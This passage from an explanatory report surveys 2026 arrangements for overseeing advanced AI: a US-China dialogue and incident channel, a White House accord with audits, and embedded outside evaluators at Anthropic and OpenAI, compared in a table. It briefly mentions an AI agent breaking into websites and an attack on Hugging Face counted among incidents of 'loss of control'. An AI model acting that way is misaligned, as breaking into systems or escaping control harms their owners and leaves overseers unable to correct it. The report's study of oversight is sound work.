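The American and Chinese governments have begun with measures of that kind. In late September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep humans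 in control and set up the channel.

The governments could use the incident channel to ask the first question in the invented case, but they would have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggests that one could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That promise covers conduct inside each country's armed forces, which the other country cannot inspect.

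The other arrangements are between American companies and outside evaluators. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, and outside audits. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also aimed to have a board committee at each company review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

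In September, Anthropic and OpenAI separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The six evaluators cannot see some material, including customer data and, in general, the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove details in a few categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic removed too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This arrangement closely resembles managed access, with a simple way to air disputes.

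OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will study four areas over four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Evaluators must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee it has not approved in advance, and none of them can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI said it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

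The companies still largely decide who evaluates them and what the evaluators see. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, Accenture, a consulting firm that is already its business partner. The table shows what each arrangement contains.

| Arrangement | Verification | Dispute settlement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
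| US-China dialogue | None | Talks, with no set procedure | None |
| US-China incident channel | None; each side reports on itself | Could carry questions | None |
| Understanding on military AI | None | None | None |
| White House accord | Auditors the companies hire | Review by a board committee | None |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Broad access, with exceptions | METR may publicly dispute cuts | Publicity |
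| OpenAI's evaluators | Access for set topics | A dispute-resolution protocol; evaluators may describe their limits | Publicity |

China could not learn from any of these arrangements whether an American company had crossed a training threshold. The evaluators mainly study whether models are safe, and Anthropic says that, for commercial reasons, it may be unable to publish computing and training details.

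For now, stronger enforcement comes from national law. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to change its practices or pay damages, but a foreign government that suspected an illegal training run could not count on an American prosecutor to take up its complaint.
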